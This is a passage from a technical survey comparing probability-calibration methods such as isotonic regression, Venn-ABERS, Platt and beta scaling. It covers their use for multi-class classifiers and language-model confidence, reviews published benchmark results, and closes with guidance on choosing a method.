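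Before rescaling, one-versus-rest targets *class-wise* calibration, which means that for every class, a fraction p of the cases given probability p of belonging to it do belong to it. Top-versus-all targets *confidence* calibration, which means that a fraction p of the predictions made with confidence p are right, counting all classes together. Le Coz and colleagues warn that top-versus-all, their method, is unlikely to improve class-wise calibration. A dermatologist whose program answers "harmless mole" with 80% confidence may care most about how much of the other 20% belongs to melanoma, which top-versus-all does not calibrate. Confidence calibration can also hide differences between predicted classes, for example if "spam" is right more often than "newsletter" at the same confidence. *Top-label* calibration, a stricter standard due to Gupta and Ramdas, requires the confidence to be right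 separately for each predicted class.

### Venn-ABERS with several classes

Manokhin (2017) extends Venn-ABERS to many classes by training a classifier for every pair of classes, recalibrating each one and combining the results. Ten classes need 45 classifiers, but 1,000 classes need 499,500. In *Calibrating Multi-Class Models*, Johansson, Löfström and Boström (2021) avoid this by keeping one multi-class model and recalibrating only the probability of the class it predicts. If the model classifies a new email as spam, spam becomes the positive class and all other classes together become the negative class. The usual two isotonic fits then give two probabilities that the email is spam, which the log-loss rule merges into one.

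The event is the same as in top-versus-all, but the calibration cases include emails for which the model predicted another class. This matters for low scores. A spam score of 0.4 may be the highest of the three or may come second to a newsletter score of 0.5. Suppose these two situations are equally common, and emails with that spam score are spam 50% of the time in the first and 30% of the time in the second. The fit gives 0.4 to all of them, but the user sees this number only when spam is the prediction, so the stated confidence is too low by 0.1. Scores above one half don't have this problem, because a class with more than half of the total probability is always the prediction.

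Venn-ABERS can also use the top-versus-all data directly. Each calibration case contributes its confidence and whether the prediction was right. These pairs are exchangeable with the new case's pair, so the validity theorem holds for the event "the prediction is right". Fitting separately for each predicted class extends the guarantee to top-label calibration, but leaves fewer cases for each fit.

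Johansson and colleagues tested their version on 20 small data sets with 3 to 11 classes. It lowered the average ECE from 0.140 to 0.027 for decision trees, from 0.071 to 0.030 for random forests, and from 0.084 to 0.038 for boosted trees. Platt scaling, applied in the same way, did about equally well. Accuracy fell by one to two percentage points because a third of the training data was set aside for calibration.

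Johansson and colleagues' results include a case of the underconfidence expected from the merging rules. One data set describes 178 wines of three kinds, which leaves about 53 calibration cases, or 18 per class. With 18 positives, the merged probability cannot exceed 0.95, but the boosted trees were right almost 98% of the time. Venn-ABERS raised the trees' ECE from 0.020 to 0.055, and they describe its highest probabilities as too conservative.

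They also compared the average interval with the accuracy on each data set. For random forests and boosted trees, the accuracy was almost always inside the interval. For decision trees it was outside on 8 of the 20 data sets, which they attribute to the very narrow intervals that trees produce. The mismatch between calibration cases and predictions may also have contributed. On a data set with 11 classes, the trees were right 71.9% of the time, while the average interval was 67.0% to 68.6%.

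### Two scores from a language model

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One-versus-rest can't be applied to an open question, because there is no fixed list of possible answers. The natural event is the one from top-versus-all, "this answer is correct", and the score can be the probability of the answer's tokens or a confidence that the model writes in words or numbers.

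Token probabilities are finer-grained, but they are not always available or meaningful. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could not get usable token probabilities from the companies behind two kinds of model they tested. They also point out that reasoning before the answer distorts these probabilities. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

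Stated confidence works with any model but is coarse. In one test, 91% of the confidences from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% of those from models trained to reason at length before answering. An isotonic fit to such scores has only about twenty possible inputs, and it gives the same calibrated confidence to every answer with a stated 95%.

### Yes-or-no questions

In an early study, *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024) used yes-or-no questions, which fit the two-class methods directly. The questions came from BoolQ, a collection based on Wikipedia passages, and the model was Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. The score was the probability the model gave the token "Yes" at the start of its answer. The model was already trained, so they needed no training set. They fitted an inductive Venn-ABERS predictor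 on 2,541 questions and tested it on another 10,156.

Venn-ABERS was compared with temperature scaling over a wide range of temperatures. With one way of reading the token probabilities, temperature scaling had its lowest ECE at a temperature of about 1.8, and the ECE rose quickly on either side. With another, the best temperature was about 33. Venn-ABERS had a low ECE at every temperature from 1 upwards.

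Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, which explains this stability. If the calculation uses only the raw numbers for the two answer tokens, changing the temperature doesn't change that order. If it includes the whole vocabulary, the order can change, so the stability was observed in experiments but isn't guaranteed. Both methods did badly at temperatures below 1, probably because many probabilities round to exactly 0 or 1 and become tied.

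The comparison somewhat favours Venn-ABERS, because anyone with 2,541 labelled questions would also use them to fit the temperature and so avoid a bad one. Giovannotti and Gammerman left questions with more than two answers, and answers of any length, to future work.

### Recalibrating stated confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into a multiple-choice test with four possible answers per question. They gave it to GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemma 3 27B from Google, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and Qwen 80B from Alibaba. The models had to answer with a single number, without reasoning first. In a separate step, each model saw the question and its own answer again and chose one of ten phrases to describe its confidence, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to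 "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

The score was the midpoint of the chosen range. Kumaran and colleagues fitted an isotonic regression for each model on 1,000 questions and tested it on another 1,000. For comparison, they recalibrated the token probabilities with temperature scaling. The table gives the ECE and the area under the ROC curve, with correct answers as the positive cases.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, stated, after isotonic | ECE, token, after temperature scaling | Area, stated | Area, token |
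|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.107 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Isotonic regression cut the ECE of stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to at most 0.032. Kumaran and colleagues give the lowest ECE afterwards as 0.005, although their table has 0.001 for GPT-4o. The 0.001 is partly luck, because GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the test questions correctly, and for a model that accurate, chance alone typically makes the accuracy on two sets of 1,000 questions differ by about 0.017.

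For all four models, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the token probabilities but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration with a non-decreasing map cannot close the gap in telling them apart. Suppose GPT-4o's stated confidence and token probabilities each took only two values, with half of the answers at each. With the stated confidence's area under the ROC curve of 0.55, GPT-4o would be right on about 68% of the answers at the upper value and 59% at the lower. With the token probabilities' area of 0.75, it would be right on about 86% and 41%. A system that passes doubtful answers to a person should use the token probabilities here, despite their higher ECE.

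When the models could decline to answer, their recalibrated stated confidence helped to predict which questions they would decline. This held for all four models, even after Kumaran and colleagues had accounted for the token probabilities. Stated confidence seems to reveal more about what a model will do than about whether it is right.

### Hard and easy questions

A recalibration map for language models usually covers questions of very different difficulty. Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The average stated confidence was 88%, but only 79% of the answers were right. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions, which were easier for them.

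The LifeEval test is designed to vary only difficulty. A model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and gives a probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US life tables. The models' probabilities averaged 34.2% for a margin of 1 year, where the actual figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, where the actual figure was 92.0%.

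One non-decreasing map could correct these averages by lowering 0.342 to 0.096 and raising 0.805 to 0.92. A single map can correct for the effect of difficulty as long as a model's stated confidence is lower on harder questions. This was true of the reasoning models, whose stated and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. In the most extreme case, Claude Haiku 3 from Anthropic, overconfidence rose by about one percentage point for every point of added difficulty, so its stated confidence barely responded to difficulty. On this test its stated confidence averaged 80% and its accuracy was 53%, so a recalibration map could do little more than replace every value with 53%.

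Newer models also err in different directions. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions in four categories, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two lowest Brier scores, 0.103, and was underconfident in all four categories, which a single upward correction should reduce. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. It was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on the unanswerable questions.

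A map fitted to one model therefore cannot be relied on for another, and it may not even suit the same model at different settings. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort and 0.117 at the standard level. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did not test recalibration.

### Right on average, wrong for both groups

A single calibration map can't separate easy questions from hard ones when the model states the same confidence for both. Suppose a model states 0.9 on every question, and half the questions are about science and half are logic puzzles. It is right on 95% of the science questions and 65% of the puzzles. Isotonic regression uses only the stated confidence, so it maps 0.9 to the average accuracy, 0.80. This is perfectly calibrated over all questions, with an ECE of 0. But it is underconfident by 0.15 on science and overconfident by 0.15 on logic, so a user who asks only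 one kind of question always gets a miscalibrated probability.

If the system sends answers with a confidence below 0.75 to a person, it sends none, although it should send every puzzle. Separate maps for the two subjects would give confidences of 0.95 and 0.65 and lower the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375. No map that uses only the stated confidence can do this, for the same reason that recalibration can't remove what Perez-Lebel and colleagues call grouping regret.

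Separate maps leave less calibration data for each map, though. Suppose 1,000 calibration questions cover ten subjects equally, again with a stated confidence of 0.9 throughout and an accuracy of about 80%. An accuracy estimated from all 1,000 questions is typically off by 0.013, and one estimated from a single subject's 100 questions by 0.04. Splitting therefore reduces the error only if the subjects' true accuracies typically differ from the common average by more than about 0.04.

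The user may also not know which groups to separate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for them automatically. For every labelled example they compute the error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the stated confidence. They then train a small neural network to arrange the examples so that neighbours' errors tend to have the same sign and don't cancel when averaged. A penalty for having too few neighbours stops the network from isolating every example and fitting noise. The average error among a new question's neighbours shows how far to raise or lower its confidence.

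They first tried this on 10,000 artificial points in three clusters. In one cluster the stated confidence was correct, and in the other two the true log-odds were higher or lower than the stated ones by 1. A stated probability of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a true rate of 0.50, 0.73 or 0.27, depending on the cluster. If the clusters are equally common, these rates average 0.5, so isotonic regression leaves the stated probability unchanged. The reliability diagram for all points together looked almost perfect, but the method's error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors on new points.

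Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested twelve language models on four sets of real questions and found such regions in many of the combinations, but not all. Some models erred in mostly the same direction everywhere, which one map can correct. Where strong opposing errors occurred, isotonic regression and temperature scaling were less effective, and the local correction reduced the calibration error in the worst regions. Unlike a map of the confidence, the local correction needs the questions themselves and enough labelled examples to train a network. The artificial test used 8,000 examples for training, eight times as many as Kumaran and colleagues used for each isotonic fit.

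## What the comparative experiments found

### The Adult data, 2015

In a 2015 paper, Vovk and colleagues introduced inductive Venn-ABERS predictors and compared them with isotonic regression and Platt scaling. Their main data set was Adult, US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They tried six learning algorithms, including bagged trees, which average many decision trees grown on resampled data. In a small run, each algorithm had 4,000 cases for training, 1,000 for calibration, and 43,842 for testing.

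Each table entry gives the log loss followed by the Brier score. The paper uses base-2 logarithms and multiplies the Brier score by 4, so a constant forecast of one half scores 1 on both.

| Algorithm | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Venn-ABERS | Cross-fold Venn-ABERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.5226 / 0.4463 | ∞ / 0.4378 | 0.5117 / 0.4370 | 0.5102 / 0.4368 |
| Bagged trees | 0.4949 / 0.4225 | ∞ / 0.4153 | 0.4733 / 0.4123 | 0.4602 / 0.3990 |
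| Logistic regression | 0.5111 / 0.4470 | ∞ / 0.4417 | 0.4981 / 0.4377 | 0.4948 / 0.4342 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.5534 / 0.4670 | ∞ / 0.4329 | 0.4839 / 0.4311 | 0.4747 / 0.4227 |
| Neural network | 0.5175 / 0.4525 | ∞ / 0.4574 | 0.5023 / 0.4440 | 0.4805 / 0.4234 |
| Support vector machine | 0.5221 / 0.4550 | ∞ / 0.4450 | 0.5015 / 0.4408 | 0.4997 / 0.4375 |

Isotonic regression had an infinite log loss for all six algorithms. A single test case that contradicts a probability of 0 or 1 makes the loss infinite, and Vovk and colleagues chose not to clip the probabilities. On the Brier score, isotonic regression beat Platt scaling for five of the six. Venn-ABERS was better still for all six, but by less than 1% except with the neural network, where the gain was 2.9%.

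The cross-fold version came first in every row. It uses all 5,000 cases for both training and calibration and merges the forecasts of several models, whereas the other methods recalibrate one model trained on 4,000 cases. Vovk and colleagues say this advantage is "undoubtedly" part of the reason for its lead. They did not test a cross-fold version of isotonic regression or Platt scaling, so we can't tell from the last column how much of the lead comes from Venn-ABERS itself.

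Isotonic regression and inductive Venn-ABERS had nearly the same Brier scores with the full training set of 32,561 cases. The difference was larger on very small data sets. In Vovk and Petej's earlier tests on nine such data sets, simplified Venn-ABERS had a better Brier score than isotonic regression in 52 of 54 combinations of algorithm and data set.

### Twenty-one classifiers on tabular data

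In January 2026, Manokhin and Grønhaug published a much broader test on tabular data with two classes. They used 21 classifiers, ranging from naive Bayes to recent neural networks such as TabICL, which is pretrained on other tables. They compared isotonic regression, Platt scaling, beta calibration, Venn-ABERS and Pearsonify, a newer method.

Venn-ABERS lowered the log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Isotonic regression raised it slightly and Pearsonify raised it a lot. Isotonic regression did nearly as well as the best methods on the Brier score, lowering it by 3.7% on average, compared with 4.1% for Venn-ABERS and 3.9% for beta calibration.

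These averages don't show how often recalibration failed. Beta calibration lowered the log loss in 67.1% of cases, Venn-ABERS in 63.2% and Platt scaling in 49.8%. A method that halves the loss of one poor classifier and makes three good ones 2% worse still has an average change of −11%. Venn-ABERS helped less often than beta calibration but had the best average because it had fewer extreme failures and slightly more extreme successes.

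Recalibration seldom improved the strongest classifiers. TabICL, which had the best average rank on log loss, did better without recalibration than with any of the five methods. So did CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, and the explainable boosting machine, which adds up simple curves for each feature. Recalibration generally improved linear discriminant analysis, a much older method that separates the classes with a straight boundary.

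However, the uncalibrated classifier trained on all the training data, while the recalibrated one gave up part of it for the calibration set, so the comparison mixes the effect of recalibration with the effect of training on less data. For example, if a classifier has a log loss of 0.300 with all the data and 0.306 with the smaller set, and the recalibration map lowers 0.306 to 0.303, the map helped, but the comparison shows log loss rising by 1%. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Their results therefore understate how much the maps help, particularly for classifiers that had little miscalibration to correct. The comparison is still the right one for someone who has no spare data and must decide whether to set some aside for calibration.

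### CalArena

Berta and colleagues avoided this problem in *CalArena*, which they published in May 2026 and revised in October. They collected stored predictions for 1,791 pairs of a model and a data set. For each pair, they fitted the map to the model's predictions on a validation set and scored it on a separate test set. The classifier is the same before and after recalibration, so any change in the score comes from the map.

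Berta and colleagues measure *Post-Hoc Improvement*, the average loss of the original probabilities on the test cases minus that of the recalibrated ones. For the spam filter whose Brier score falls from 0.20 to 0.1875, it is 0.0125. No map of the score can add discrimination, so any gain must come from better calibration, and any discrimination that the map destroys reduces the gain. Berta and colleagues rank methods mainly by the Brier score because the log loss can be infinite.

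The table gives each method's rank by average improvement, first on the Brier score and then on the log loss. Each ranking has 20 entries, including the original probabilities, except on ImageNet, where it has ten. TabRepo and TabArena are collections of results on tabular data, with older kinds of model in TabRepo and newer ones in TabArena.

| Benchmark | Pairs | No recalibration | Isotonic regression | Centred isotonic | Venn-ABERS |
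|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo, two classes | 832 | 18 / 16 | 12 / 20 | 5 / 19 | 9 / 4 |
| TabArena, two classes | 314 | 17 / 17 | 10 / 18 | 6 / 19 | 9 / 7 |
| Images, two classes | 13 | 20 / 17 | 8 / 18 | 13 / 20 | 1 / 1 |
| TabRepo, more classes | 520 | 15 / 11 | 8 / 18 | 5 / 17 | 13 / 12 |
| TabArena, more classes | 84 | 6 / 5 | 11 / 20 | 7 / 18 | 16 / 10 |
| Images, more classes | 20 | 18 / 15 | 6 / 17 | 9 / 16 | 7 / 6 |
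| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 8 | 6 / 5 | 8 / 9 | 7 / 8 | not run |

With two classes, Venn-ABERS beat isotonic regression on both log loss and Brier score in all three benchmarks. With more classes, it still did better on log loss but worse on Brier score. Rankings can make tiny differences look large, though. On the two-class TabRepo data, the top-ranked method improved the Brier score by 0.0036 and isotonic regression, ranked twelfth, improved it by 0.0023, each with a margin of error of about 0.004.

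The gains on images were about ten times larger. In the two-class image experiments, Venn-ABERS lowered the Brier score by 0.035 and the log loss by 1.15. A log loss can fall that far only if the networks had been making very confident mistakes. These experiments used only three data sets. Venn-ABERS came fourth in Berta and colleagues' main ranking, which counts how often a method beats the others instead of averaging its gains.

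With two classes, the three methods that won most often all use smooth curves of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)): quadratic scaling (a sigmoid with an added squared term), Platt scaling applied to log-odds, and beta calibration. Berta and colleagues had developed both quadratic scaling and the method that won most often with more classes. They released the predictions and the code, so anyone can rerun the comparison.

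### Why smooth maps did better

Unlike smooth, strictly increasing maps, stepped maps lose the classifier's ranking within each block. They also fit noise in the calibration labels, while a curve with two or three parameters can fit little of it.

On ImageNet, histogram binning with ten equal-sized bins lowered accuracy by 73.7 percentage points, although it improved the ECE by 0.028. The bins were far too wide for such rare classes, as they were on CIFAR-100, and no probability could exceed about 1%. Isotonic regression lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, but it still worsened the Brier score by 0.015.

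Berta and colleagues use centred isotonic regression, which joins the centres of the blocks with straight lines, to show the value of smoothness. It improved the Brier score more on average than plain isotonic regression on five of the seven benchmarks. The exceptions were the two image benchmarks other than ImageNet. One possible reason is that overconfident networks produce many outputs close to 0 and 1, where the true curve bends too sharply for straight lines between a few points to follow.

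Centred isotonic regression did as badly as plain isotonic regression on log loss, because smoothing the middle of the curve does not remove the fitted values of 0 and 1 at its ends. The average losses are finite only because scoring software usually replaces a probability of 0 with a tiny positive number, so they depend partly on the number chosen.

Restrictions other than smoothness also help. Berta and colleagues used CatBoost as a recalibration map, with the classifier's probability as its only input. Limiting the trees to three levels improved the results, as did forcing the output never to fall as the input rises, and combining the two worked best. Isotonic regression also never lets the output fall, but it has no equivalent of the depth limit.

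Venn-ABERS has a further weakness with several classes, where *CalArena* applies it one-versus-rest and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If an image has a 0.91 chance of belonging to one class and a 0.01 chance for each of nine others, the merging rule raises each 0.01 to about 0.02 in blocks of about 100 cases. Even if the top probability stays at 0.91, the total becomes 1.09, and rescaling lowers the top probability to 0.83. This would explain why Venn-ABERS worsened the ECE by 0.001 and 0.010 on the two tabular benchmarks with more than two classes, while isotonic regression improved it on both. *CalArena* does not report whether the errors were underconfident, so the explanation remains untested.

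### Random forests

In 2025, Shaker and Hüllermeier tested whether improving a random forest works better than recalibrating it, using 30 two-class data sets. They compared several recalibration methods against a default forest of 100 trees, a forest with tuned settings and a forest of 500 trees. The table gives averages over the data sets.

| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
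| Default forest | 88.2% | 0.0856 | 0.340 | 0.081 |
| Tuned forest | 87.4% | 0.0881 | 0.302 | 0.077 |
| Large forest | 88.4% | 0.0848 | 0.303 | 0.081 |
| Platt scaling | 87.0% | 0.0898 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Beta calibration | 87.0% | 0.0929 | 0.424 | 0.092 |
| Isotonic regression | 86.8% | 0.0960 | 1.022 | 0.080 |
| Venn-ABERS | 86.7% | 0.0952 | 0.309 | 0.064 |

All three forests without recalibration had better Brier scores than any of the four recalibration methods. Venn-ABERS had the lowest ECE, but part of that lead may come from how ECE is calculated. In a test on artificial data, Shaker and Hüllermeier found that isotonic regression and Venn-ABERS concentrated their outputs in fewer bins. Bins with many cases give a less noisy estimate and so a lower ECE.

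The experiments used one tenth of each data set for calibration, so half of the data sets had fewer than 60 calibration cases and the smallest had 13. The forests without recalibration could also train on that tenth. Two of the 30 data sets appear to be the same one under different names, since they have the same size and identical results in every column.

The results on individual data sets fit the underconfidence that the merging formula predicts. Venn-ABERS had a better Brier score than isotonic regression on 17 of the 30, mostly those where the classes were hard to separate. On a data set where the forests were right 99% of the time, isotonic regression did better, scoring 0.0070 to Venn-ABERS's 0.0128.

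Random forests can also be calibrated without setting aside training data. Each tree trains on a random resample that leaves out about a third of the cases, so the trees that weren't trained on a case can score it for calibration. Shaker and Hüllermeier found that using these *out-of-bag* scores instead of a separate calibration set improved the accuracy, Brier score and log loss of both isotonic regression and Venn-ABERS.

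### Where the studies agree and clash

In all four studies, Venn-ABERS had a lower log loss than plain isotonic regression, usually by a wide margin. With two classes, its Brier score was also lower on average in every study, but the gap was small and depended on how much calibration data there was.

The studies disagree about Platt scaling, probably because there are two versions of it. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that it lowered the log loss only half the time, whereas it was one of the best methods in *CalArena*. Berta and colleagues found that it ranked sixth, second and second on the Brier score in the two-class benchmarks when they fitted the sigmoid to log-odds, but 13th, 14th and 16th when they fitted it to probabilities, as scikit-learn does. Only the log-odds version can leave an already calibrated classifier unchanged.

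The experiments also disagree on whether recalibration is worthwhile. Most methods improved the average Brier score in *CalArena*, while recalibration made the random forests worse. Recalibrating the forests took data away from training and often left only a few dozen calibration cases, whereas *CalArena* used existing validation predictions. Its two-class models also had more to gain. *CalArena* chose the settings with the best area under the ROC curve, which ignores calibration, so the selected models could be badly calibrated.

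None of these experiments used language models, which Berta and colleagues list as future work. The *CalArena* rankings could change if the methods were tuned, because every method ran with fixed settings.

### Running costs

Isotonic regression needs a calibration set but very little computation. Venn-ABERS is slower at prediction time, although once its tables are built, finding the pair of probabilities for each case takes only one binary search. Much of the overhead that Manokhin and Grønhaug measured may therefore come from the software. In *CalArena*, only very fast methods could be fitted separately to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Venn-ABERS was not among those that ran.

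The classifier itself often uses more computing resources than the recalibration step. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that peak training memory roughly doubled with every recalibration method. TabICL is slow at making predictions, so scoring the calibration set made its training take far longer. CatBoost often trained faster because it had fewer cases to learn from. Cross-fold Venn-ABERS must train one model per fold and run all of them on each new case.

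For random forests, tuning takes longer to train but gives fast predictions, and a larger forest has the opposite costs.

### Choosing a method

Any comparison of recalibration methods should include the original probabilities. Someone who already has a few hundred validation predictions can fit the maps on one half, compare their Brier scores with the original classifier's on the other half, and, if a map scores best, refit it on all the predictions. Without such predictions, more training data or better settings may help more than recalibration, particularly for a strong classifier.

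For two classes and a small calibration set, beta calibration or Platt scaling on log-odds is the best starting point. Venn-ABERS is a good choice when the calibration curve may have an unusual shape and a confident mistake would have serious consequences, or when the user wants to see the pair of probabilities it produces. The single probability made by merging that pair is less suitable for a classifier that is nearly always right, unless the calibration set is large.

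Plain isotonic regression becomes competitive once there are thousands of calibration cases. It is fast and works well for decisions at a cost threshold, but its probabilities need clipping to guarantee a finite log loss. Centred isotonic regression is usually better on tabular data when the ranking of cases within isotonic regression's constant blocks matters, though it also needs clipping.

Fitting a separate isotonic or Venn-ABERS map for each class is a poor default when there are many classes. On ImageNet, temperature scaling, which has a single parameter, lowered the Brier score by 0.003 without changing any predicted class, while fitting a separate isotonic map for each of the 1,000 classes made the score worse.
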